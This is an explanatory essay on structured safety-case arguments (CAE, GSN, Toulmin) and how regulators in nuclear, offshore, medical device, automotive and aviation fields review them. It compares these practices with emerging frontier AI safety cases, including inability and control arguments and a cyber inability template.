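# Structured arguments for reviewing AI safety cases

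## What a safety case is and how its argument is drawn

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, railways and defence have long written safety cases, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Every safety case has one main statement, the top-level claim, which the rest of the document is meant to establish. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety.

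*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks the definition into four components. The objectives state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough, for example that the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event stays below some number. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results, expert reports and records of attempts to break the system, supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. On this account, a folder of test results or a checklist of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why the results or practices make the system safe enough. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so readers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument persuades them otherwise.

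Three parties normally handle a safety case. The developer writes it ahead of a major decision, such as whether to build, buy, license or release a system. A reviewer, preferably independent of the developer, looks for faults in it. The decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then read it and decide. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. In some industries the developer starts the case before the system exists and revises it for as long as the system runs.

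### Toulmin's model of argument

Early safety cases were written in prose. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the shift to explicit arguments to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety-critical functions, including the shutdown system. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. For years afterwards, the arguments were often convincing but still hard to find in the text. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to follow the reasoning.

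Some of the people who set out to fix this drew on Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who in the 1950s proposed a model of how people argue outside mathematics. In one of his examples, the *claim* is that a man called Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. The *grounds* are that he is a Swede. The *warrant*, which connects the two, is that hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics. A *qualifier*, "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim. Toulmin also included *backing*, which is further support for the warrant, such as figures on church membership, and the *rebuttal*, which is a circumstance that would invalidate the inference, such as Peterson's having been born to Catholic parents.

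The warrant matters most for safety cases because people tend to leave it out. The McDaniel College Writing Center describes it in a student guide as the underlying assumption that must be true for the claim to be logical, and adds that writers rarely state it. Toulmin's original model covered a single step of reasoning. Later writers chained these steps, using the claim of one as grounds for the next, which produced the branching shape of a modern safety case.

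Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Classical logic separates the form of an argument from its subject, so anyone who accepts the premises of a correct deduction must accept the conclusion, whatever the topic. Toulmin gave up that separation because he was concerned with disputes in ethics or aesthetics, where the parties may not share premises. In Rushby's view, engineers are uncertain about the world and do not need a new kind of logic. The disagreement greatly affects how a reviewer should judge an argument, but it has little effect on how to draw one, since both camps want the warrant in writing.

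### The elements of CAE and GSN

The two dominant notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s. The definitions below follow Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, Rushby's account of side-claims, and, for GSN, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The last column gives the closest of Toulmin's terms, though some match only loosely.

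| Notation | Element | Meaning | Nearest term in Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | Claim | A statement that is either true or false | Claim |
| CAE | Argument | The approach that connects a claim to its support | Warrant |
| CAE | Side-claim, or side-warrant | The condition under which that approach works | Warrant |
| CAE | Evidence | A reference to a report, analysis or record | Grounds |
| GSN | Goal (rectangle) | A claim | Claim |
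| GSN | Strategy (parallelogram) | The inference from supporting goals to the goal above | Warrant |
| GSN | Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence | Grounds |
| GSN | Context (box with rounded ends) | Definitions, or the setting in which to read a goal or strategy | None |
| GSN | Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | Rebuttal, turned round |
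| GSN | Justification (oval marked J) | The reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | Backing |

GSN has two kinds of arrow: a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in context of". Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself. A small hollow diamond under a box marks a branch that the author has not yet developed. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

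An author might argue that a system has a property because each of its parts has it. This works for some properties. For example, if no component of a program can raise a runtime error, the whole program may well be free of them. Rushby points out that it fails for others, since nobody can show that an airplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. In the CAE side-claim, the author explains why the step works for this property and this way of combining the parts. Adelard sorts the usual steps into five types, or blocks. An author can decompose a claim into parts, substitute an equivalent system, make a vague claim concrete, calculate one claim from others, or tie a claim directly to evidence. Because each block covers a single step, the conditions for using it soundly can be fairly exact.

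Rushby finds that CAE and GSN differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE users put more weight on the justification of each step and GSN users on the overall structure. He objects that GSN authors may connect a goal to its sub-goals without giving a strategy, so different readers may supply different reasons for the connection. He also objects that the meaning of a context box is unsettled. Patrick Graydon of NASA distinguished three readings of it and warned that there could be serious consequences if people read it differently.

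Neither notation kept Toulmin's qualifier, so both use the same rectangle for a goal that is almost certainly true and one that is barely plausible. Rushby wants authors to mark every step to show whether the premises imply the conclusion or only suggest it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a medical advice assistant. Its safety team claims that the assistant does not recommend unsafe drug doses, and the evidence is that the team put 3,000 test questions to it and found no unsafe answer. In CAE the argument might look like this:

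```
CLAIM C1      The assistant does not recommend unsafe drug doses.
  |
ARGUMENT A1   Generalise from a sample of questions to the
  |           questions that patients ask.
  |
  +-- SIDE-CLAIM W1   The test questions resemble those of patients.
  |
  +-- SUBCLAIM C2     The assistant gave no unsafe answer to
        |             3,000 test questions.
        |
      EVIDENCE E1     Test report: questions, answers, gradings.
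```

The same argument in GSN:

```
GOAL G1       The assistant does not recommend unsafe drug doses.
  |             - context C1: adult patients; "unsafe" means outside
  |               the range in the national drug formulary
  |
STRATEGY S1   Argue from results on a sample of questions.
  |             - assumption A1: the test questions resemble
  |               those of patients
  |             - justification J1: trials on real patients would
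  |               expose them to unsafe advice
  |
GOAL G2       The assistant gave no unsafe answer to
  |           3,000 test questions.
  |
SOLUTION Sn1  Test report: questions, answers, gradings.
```

The key assumption, that the test questions resemble those of patients, appears in CAE as side-claim W1, beside the argument node, and in GSN as the oval A1, attached to the strategy. The placement makes little logical difference, because the top-level claim needs the assumption to be true in either case. But a reviewer may react differently to the two drawings. W1 is a claim like any other, so it looks unfinished with nothing beneath it, and the obvious response is to ask for evidence, such as a comparison of the test set with questions that patients have put to pharmacists. A1 is by definition a statement without support, so the GSN drawing looks complete. To defend the assumption in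 GSN, a team would have to turn it into a goal and build an argument under it. Adelard, in its notes on GSN, suggests using an explicit assumption to signal uncertainty or to mark a question that another party is answering. CAE users can do the same, since Robin Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow them to mark a claim as an assumption.

Both notations let an author leave the assumption unwritten. Adelard treats the argument node as optional when the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well, and the GSN standard lets an author place a solution directly under a goal. The diagram then has only two boxes, one for the claim and one for the test report. Under GSN's rules, an author who connects them is asserting that the report is enough to establish the claim.

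If the team took its questions from a pharmacology textbook, each one would name a single, correctly spelled drug and concern an adult of normal weight. Real patients misspell brand names, ask about a four-year-old, give weights in pounds and mention their kidney disease three messages later. The test report and the count of 3,000 would be accurate, but the assistant might still be telling people to take dangerous doses. A reviewer who checked the two boxes one at a time would find no fault with the report, because the fault is in the line between them. If the company opened the service to parents of small children a year later, a team whose drawing included W1 could see which part of the case no longer held, rather than relying on memory as it would with the two-box drawing.

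The notation has a place to record the assumption, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will think of it. The drawings above omit at least two other assumptions: that the graders can recognise an unsafe dose, and that patients will use the same version the team tested.

### Valid and sound arguments

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. Rushby gives the example that all men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, and therefore Spiderman is mortal. This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unsound because the second premise is false.

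The two-box version of the drug-dose argument is not valid, since "no unsafe answer in 3,000 tests" can be true while "no unsafe doses for patients" is false. Writing in the assumption of resemblance narrows the gap without closing it, because even a faithful sample of 3,000 can miss a rare failure. A strictly valid version needs a stronger premise:

1. The assistant gave no unsafe answer to the 3,000 test questions.
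2. If the assistant gives no unsafe answer to these questions, it gives none to patients.
3. Therefore the assistant gives no unsafe answer to patients.

This argument is valid, but few reviewers would accept its second line as written. The alternative is to weaken the conclusion, for example to a claim that unsafe answers occur less often than some stated rate. Either repair improves the case, even though the evidence has not changed, because it moves the doubt from an unstated jump between test and patient to a sentence that a reviewer can dispute.

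Of the two properties, a diagram helps a reviewer check validity. It shows which statements are meant to support which, so the reviewer can take a single step and ask whether the supporting statements could all be true while the statement they support is false. Software can do this check if the author has written the argument in formal logic. People are less reliable at it. Rushby cites work by Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacious reasoning in all three published assurance cases they examined, with different reviewers catching different errors.

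Rushby sees no substitute for human judgement in deciding whether the premises are true. A diagram can look just as tidy when one of them is false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group writes in its own standard that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument". To find out whether the test questions resemble those of patients, someone who knows what patients ask has to read them. The diagram provides a list of premises to check, which is useful only if the list is reasonably complete.

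Most real safety arguments are also inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Strict validity does not apply to such arguments. Logicians describe them as more or less cogent, but according to Rushby there is no generally accepted way to assess cogency. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" in Defence Standard 00-56, where *valid* presumably has its everyday sense of well-founded.

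### How safety cases reached frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system is safe to deploy. Proposals at the time, including a California bill, asked developers for evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like. In the paper, the top-level claim is only that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe over a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, defends its assumptions about the setting, splits the system into parts, and then assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts together. Clymer and colleagues drew the resulting argument in GSN, with the option of putting a probability on each node.

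They also sorted the available arguments into four categories, which much later work has kept. They expect developers to move through the categories in the following order as systems grow more capable. A developer can argue that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm (inability), that the restrictions around it would prevent it from causing the harm (control), that it could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or that AI advisers that have themselves earned trust judge it to be safe (deference).

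Even the simplest category, the inability argument, has a long list of premises. Testers must identify how the system or its users could cause the harm, then design proxy tasks that are easier to run than the real thing, but that a system must be able to do if it can cause the harm. The system must fail those tasks even after training meant to make it succeed, and that training must be good enough to bring out whatever ability is there. The system must not improve too much during deployment. The testers must also be about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues single out this last premise as hard to justify, because no team will think of everything. They rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, maximum strength and ability to scale to very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

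The drug-dose case involves far less harm than a catastrophe, but it is still a trustworthiness argument: the assistant can state a lethal dose, and the team claims that it will not. The example's two weaknesses are ones that Clymer and colleagues describe for this category. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in testing and in use, and W1 is the claim that there is no such difference. Black swans are inputs rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to turn up in deployment.

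Later that year the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a programme of safety case sketches. It did not think anyone could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because too many scientific questions were open. A sketch fills the gaps with guesses about future experiments, in enough detail that others can look for flaws. AISI enlisted two frontier AI companies and several research groups, including Redwood Research for control arguments and Apollo Research for evaluations that examine a model's internal workings. AISI was unsure how much structure AI safety cases should have. It thought that CAE and GSN give a standard way to set out an incomplete argument, but that most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results, whatever the notation.

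AI developers came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies stating which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. As early examples, AISI noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its draft rules for a future tier of more dangerous models, and that Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that tries to defeat the safeguards) one of its levels of protection for deployment. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks before the 2025 AI summit, and four had done so.

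Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how the two kinds of document fit together. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer could base the case on the framework and argue that the model stays below every capability threshold in it. That would show compliance, but the safety case must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release in the way the company intends. In their sketch for a current model, they define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least a thousand people. They then argue that the model is unable to pose that risk, with a margin for improvements that users might get out of it after release. Once the model exceeds that margin, the case no longer holds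 and the developer has to write a new one. They don't claim that such a case would be good enough, and the obstacles they list include a shortage of people and procedures, at both companies and regulators, for reviewing these cases effectively.

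## How safety-critical industries review safety cases

Reviewers in several older industries have established procedures for judging safety cases, but their power varies. UK nuclear operators have written formal cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil and gas companies started doing so in the 1990s, and makers of infusion pumps and automated vehicles started later. Authorities reviewing civil aircraft software mostly check how the developer built it.

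| Field | Who writes the case | Required notation | What the reviewer checks | Power to refuse | How the case stays current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | Licensed operator | None | Whether argument and evidence demonstrate safety | Regulator can withhold or withdraw permission | Updated with each modification; full review about every ten years |
| UK offshore oil and gas | Operator or owner | None | Major hazards, controls, management system | No operation without acceptance | Resubmitted on material change; full review every five years |
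| US infusion pumps | Manufacturer | Structured argument, no set diagram | Whether the case covers the pump's hazards | FDA can refuse clearance for sale | New submission for significant changes |
| Automated vehicles (UL 4600) | Manufacturer | Structured argument, no set diagram | Whether the case meets the standard | None under the standard itself | Indicators tied to claims |
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | No safety case; developer keeps process records | Not applicable | Whether development met set objectives | Authority can withhold certification | Re-verification after changes |
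| Frontier AI | Developer | None | Varies | Usually none | Mostly at the developer's discretion |

### Goal-based and prescriptive regulation

A prescriptive regulator specifies the safety measure, such as the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, and the company shows that it complied. A goal-based regulator specifies the result and lets the company choose the means. The company then has to explain in the safety case why its choice achieves the result.

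British law sets a very general requirement that employers protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The 2006 edition of *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates this with figures. HSE valued a life at £1 million, and offshore companies typically multiplied that by six to allow for uncertainty and for accidents that kill many people. On those figures, a company would have to build a £4 million fire wall that it expected to save one life over the installation's lifetime. HSE considered six the minimum multiplier and warned companies to use such calculations cautiously, in support of engineering arguments.

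Goal-based regimes still prescribe a good deal. HSE treats recognised codes and standards as good practice and does not normally accept anything less, though a company may argue that a different measure is at least as safe. For AI, Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators could turn safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would give up the flexibility that justifies safety cases. Their objection is convincing if a standard replaces the argument, but less so if it sets a minimum, since HSE already uses standards that way.

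### Nuclear power

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. A licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and much of the reviewing happens inside the operator's organisation. In *LC 14* (January 2026), a guide for inspectors, ONR expects operators to rank safety documents by the harm that could follow if the work were badly conceived or carried out, rather than by the calculated risk. Otherwise, a team that wrongly calculated a tiny risk would get a light review because of its own mistake. The highest-ranked cases may need assessment by people outside both operations and the group that wrote the case. These cases then go to the operator's Nuclear Safety Committee.

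ONR's inspectors look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but ONR's *Safety cases* guide (June 2026) tells them not to insist on any particular notation. The guide describes typical symptoms of a poor case: the plant on paper differs from the plant as built, the authors rely on expert judgement that nobody has challenged, or they work in a "good news culture" and play down what they don't know. Some of this advice comes from the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. The guide now also expects operators to disclose where they used AI to draft a case, assemble its arguments or carry out its analysis.

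ONR can require an operator to get its consent before proceeding to a new stage, and under ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) it can later modify or withdraw that consent. It does not have to examine every document. When ONR announced its *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016), it conceded that one approval requirement had created unnecessary work for itself and EDF Energy, which ran the country's power reactors. EDF Energy had needed approval for every change to its approved operating rules, however little the change mattered to safety.

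Operators update their cases whenever they modify a plant, and roughly every ten years they reassess the whole case against current standards. In ONR's example timetable, the reassessment takes about three years from plan to decision. The operator has a plan two years before submission, ONR gives its findings nine months after submission, and a decision follows about three months later.

### Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

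On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that maintenance staff had removed its relief valve earlier that day. Gas condensate leaked and ignited, the fire ruptured pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. HSE set up an offshore division in April 1991 and, as Barrell (1992) reported, gave top priority to preparing for Cullen's central recommendations.

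HSE's requirements for what companies must analyse reflect the causes of the accident. A case has to consider combinations of failures, hazardous work done at the same time as other work, and the effect of installations linked by pipeline. In his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen wrote that a requirement to produce safety cases should make people look actively for ways to reduce risks. He did not think of the case as mainly a document for the regulator.

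*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now set out the regulator's powers as reviewer. The operator of a production installation must send in its safety case at least six months before starting up, unless the regulator allows less time, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case. If the regulator later directs the operator to revise the case and finds the revision unacceptable, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it thinks the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient.

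*New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, described a two-stage assessment in the regime's early years. Staff first checked whether a case contained enough information, and specialists in each topic then examined it in detail. They sent the company an "issue note" about anything that might affect acceptance. HSE now publishes its specialists' templates on its *Safety Cases* page and encourages companies to fill them in beforehand. It has found that this speeds up the assessment.

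HSE tells its assessors to watch for ways of making risk look small. A company can divide a large risk into so many parts that each appears trivial. It can also report a low yearly risk for a dangerous area because people rarely go there. In that case, HSE prefers to calculate the risk per year of occupancy. Assessors should be particularly wary of numerical arguments against adding a safety measure when engineering judgement or good practice favours adding it.

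The regulations also require a second reviewer, the verifier, to examine safety-critical equipment throughout the life of the installation. The company must give the verifier enough information and authority to do the job, and it must keep a written note of any reservation the verifier expresses about the examination scheme. The regulator can therefore see disagreements that the company might prefer to settle privately.

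Companies have to revise the case when the installation changes. A revision that makes a "material change" takes effect only after the regulator accepts it. OEUK, the industry's trade body, quotes official guidance that a change is probably material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. That includes changes in management as well as in equipment. The company first decides whether a change is material, but HSE can challenge that decision, according to HSE's *Material change to a safety case*. The company must also review the whole case every five years, and HSE's *Thorough Reviews* suggests including staff who neither run the installation nor maintain the case.

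### Infusion pumps and automated vehicles

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to include a safety case when they apply to sell a new pump. The usual application is a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA reviewers examine whether the claims, arguments and evidence address the hazards of the pump in its intended use, including software faults and mistakes by nurses or patients. The guidance is not legally binding and does not prescribe a diagram, but the FDA can refuse clearance, without which the manufacturer cannot sell the pump.

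UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers automated vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer writes a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence in any notation. The standard lists many hazards and topics for the manufacturer to consider, and an independent assessor checks the case against the standard. UL 4600 does not set a required level of safety for the vehicle. The standard is voluntary, so an assessor can refuse to find that a case conforms but cannot keep the vehicle off the road unless a government or customer that adopts the standard adds that power.

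The most useful part of UL 4600 is its *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle detects pedestrians too late to stop, or not at all, in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. It then measures the rate of these failures on the road. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to correct the vehicle or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. Average distance driven without a crash is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

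The same method would work for the medical assistant in the earlier example, whose safety team assumed that the test questions resembled patients' questions. If no test question concerned a child, the team could track the share of live questions that do, and reopen the case once it passes, say, one percent. The team could do this only if someone had written the assumption down, because each indicator is used to check a stated claim.

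### Civil aviation software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, doesn't require a safety case. Engineers assign software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D. Most objectives concern the development process, such as tracing requirements through to the code. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

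The testing objectives are quite exact. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm should sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, the developer needs three tests:

1. Gear up, aircraft low: the alarm sounds.
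2. Gear down, aircraft low: no alarm.
3. Gear up, aircraft high: no alarm.

In this system the developer doesn't have to argue that meeting the objectives makes the software safe enough, because the committee that wrote the standard made that judgement in advance. Applicants know what to produce and reviewers know what to look for. The judgement holds only to the extent that new software resembles the software the committee had in mind. The objectives also give no failure rate. The committee offered no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because it had no confidence in the available methods.

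Neural networks fit these objectives poorly. The program that runs a neural network is short and executes most of its statements on almost any input, so a developer could achieve full statement coverage and learn little about what the model will do. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can trace a safety requirement to a particular group of them. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend AI or machine learning at any safety level.

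### The engineering record behind a case

The argument in a traditional safety case depends on a much larger engineering record. Suppose the motor of an infusion pump can keep running after it has delivered the dose and give a patient a fatal amount of morphine. The manufacturer's engineers would normally find this danger through *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. In a hazard and operability study, they ask what would happen if a flow were greater or smaller than intended, absent or reversed. HSE accepts both methods offshore but expects the company to explain why its choice suits the installation.

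Next, the engineers give the hazard a *criticality rating*, which determines how much care it needs. Car makers following ISO 26262, for example, consider how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. They use these factors to assign a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level if the hazard needs no special treatment.

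The rating leads to *safety requirements*. For the pump, one might be that a separate circuit cuts power to the motor if the flow exceeds the set rate by ten percent. The engineers can then use *failure data* to estimate whether the requirement is enough. If the controller runs away once in 100,000 hours and the cut-off fails on one occasion in 1,000, both fail together about once in 100 million hours:

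```
1/100,000 per hour  x  1/1,000  =  1/100,000,000 per hour
```

The multiplication holds only if the cut-off is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed. A power surge that damages both would make the true rate much higher, so a reviewer should ask what the two circuits share. Finally, the manufacturer needs *development controls*, such as version records and approval of changes, to ensure that the pump in the hospital is the one the engineers analysed.

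### Frontier AI on the same points

As in the other fields, a frontier AI developer writes its own safety case, but it has no stable design specification to work from. It can describe how the model should behave and document the training data and methods, but it cannot identify the component that makes the model refuse to help with a bioweapon, as a pump maker can identify the cut-off circuit. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have also neglected the parts of engineering practice that would still apply, such as managing hazards during development.

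Hazard analysis carries over best to the ordinary software around the model. Filters, user accounts, monitoring and tool permissions all have designs, so engineers can ask what happens if a filter goes offline or an account gets the wrong permissions. For the model itself, the developer needs substitutes for design evidence, mainly capability tests and red-team results. The warning from the pump calculation also applies to filters. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 100, together they miss one in 10,000 only if they fail independently, and an attacker will look for wording that gets past both.

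ONR ranks documents by the worst plausible harm, and this method can be applied to AI safety cases almost unchanged. AI developers and their critics disagree most about the probability of catastrophe, so it would be unwise to let the developer's own estimate of it determine how closely reviewers examine the case.

Failure data are harder to replace. Buhl and colleagues' limit for a mass-casualty event, for example, is one in ten million per year. If such events happen at a constant rate, *N* years without one rule out only rates above about 3/*N* per year, with 95% confidence, so confirming the limit by observation would take around 30 million years. Running more copies of the model doesn't help, because the limit applies to all of the copies together. For a safeguard that doesn't change, though, developers can collect data on less serious events, such as how often users get around it, and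 tie the data to claims as UL 4600 does. A low rate of bypasses would support the claim about the safeguard, but it would be little evidence about a rare event that the safeguard wasn't designed to stop.

Changes between model versions need something like the offshore test of material change. A new training run that makes a model more capable changes the basis of an inability argument. Access to new tools might do the same, as might users finding ways to get more out of the same model. Unlike an oil platform, a model can become more dangerous because people outside the company learn better ways to prompt it. AI developers therefore need triggers for review as well as fixed dates, and the triggers must include events outside the company. ONR's experience with EDF is a reason not to require approval for every minor update.

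The offshore review periods are too long to copy directly, since a developer may release several models in six months. Reviewers could start earlier, as the offshore regulator does when it comments on a new platform's design before the operator submits a safety case. They could also accept a range of future changes in advance, provided the developer can show that each new version stays within that range.

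The offshore regulator can demand documents relevant to a case that a company is still preparing, and ONR can specify safety documents that an operator must hand over. Reviewers of frontier AI often work by agreement with the developer, which may decide how long they can test a model and which internal results they see. A contract could give these reviewers much of what the verifier has, including adequate information, authority to investigate and a written record of reservations. The developer could even agree not to release a model without the reviewer's acceptance. But it could choose a more lenient reviewer next time, whereas an oil company cannot choose a different regulator.

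## The case for setting out every step of the argument

A developer who releases an AI model relies on an argument about its safety, whether or not anyone has written it down. The developer has some idea of how the model could cause harm, runs related tests, and concludes from the results that the release is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers' existing risk models and capability tests depend on such implicit arguments. They want developers to make the argument explicit, with precise claims and a written reason for each inference, so that a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step in dispute.

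Suppose two experts read that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, and one thinks the company can release the model while the other doesn't. If the company published only the score, they may argue at length about whether the model is "dangerous". With the whole argument in front of them, they may find that they disagree only about whether the exercises resemble an attack on a power company, and they can put that question to someone who defends power companies. Few people understand industrial control systems, experimental design and model training equally well, so a lead reviewer needs to be able to send each step to someone qualified to judge it. A written argument also makes it harder for the developer to change its position under questioning, for example from "the model can't do this" to "our filters would stop it".

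Goemans and colleagues say that some claims in their template could be false, which would invalidate its conclusion. But they expect even imperfect safety cases to make developers reason more rigorously.

### Five kinds of step

The five CAE building blocks help because a reviewer can ask much the same question whenever the same kind of step appears.

| Block | What the author does | Example | What the reviewer asks |
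|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because no type of attack poses one | Do the parts cover the whole? Could acceptable parts add up to something unacceptable? |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing | The model can't find flaws in real software because it can't find them in exercises | Are the two alike in the respects that matter? |
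| Concretion | Replaces a vague term with a precise one | "Dangerous help" becomes "help that raises a novice to professional level" | Would someone worried about the vague claim accept the precise one? |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Two filters together miss one request in 10,000 | Is the formula right, and do its conditions hold? |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim directly to a record | "The model solved 12 of 40 exercises" refers to the test log | Does the record show exactly this, and is it reliable? |

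Concretion, the step that makes a broad claim specific, is the easiest to overlook because it looks like rewording. If the team behind the medical assistant turns "safe for children" into "refuses dosing questions that mention an age under 16", the new claim leaves out questions from parents who ask about "my son" without giving his age. By the evidence incorporation step, the claim should be narrow enough that anyone can check it against the record. If the reviewer has to interpret the record, the author has probably left out an earlier step.

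Clymer and colleagues also use the phrase "building block", but they apply it to their sixteen example arguments, such as an argument from monitoring. Each of these is a whole line of reasoning about AI and would take several CAE steps to write out.

### The cyber inability template

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template concerns a hypothetical system, not present models. Models' cyber capabilities have risen sharply since then, and the developer of a leading model might now have to rely on the model's safeguards instead.

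The outline below follows one branch of the template from top to bottom, with the original labels but shortened wording. Each "assumes" line shows what the step beneath it depends on.

```
O      The system's overall risk is acceptable.
  |      assumes: the list of risk areas is complete, and the
  |      risks are still acceptable when added together
C1.1   It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  |      assumes: every attack is either conventional or novel
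C2.1   It poses none through conventional attacks.
  |      assumes: the developer chose the right scenarios
C3.1   It cannot uplift a technical non-expert in attacking
  |    critical national infrastructure.
  |      assumes: the exercises and the pass mark are adequate
C4.1   It stays below the pass mark on exercises in finding flaws.
  |      assumes: the test set-ups cover the ways people would use it
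C6.1   It stays below the pass mark in a particular set-up.
  |      assumes: the testers brought out its full ability
C7.1   Its measured score was below the pass mark.
  |
E7.1   Test results and independent review.
```

Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on acceptable risk in their objective, although Clymer and colleagues had suggested one. They thought that nobody could yet connect test scores to a probability of harm, so a number would give a false impression of rigour. They admit that "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, which is a weakness in a method that depends on precise claims. They expect developers to support the list of risk areas with outside assessments or established hazard analysis methods.

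This step assumes that every attack is either conventional or novel. The paper gives no evidence for this because it treats the two categories as opposites and the assumption as logically true. But it defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities and a currently unknown method. An attack that researchers have published but nobody has yet carried out fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as everything that isn't conventional would close this gap. The novel branch would then include some attacks that the developer could have tested for, so monitoring after release would be a weaker way to deal with it.

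Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The technical non-expert in C3.1 might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. "Uplift" means the model raises this person to at least the next tier, the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

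Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models. A model might fail at a routine step that any analyst could manage, yet write code that few analysts could. Goemans and colleagues also warn that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity agencies to find out what they have missed.

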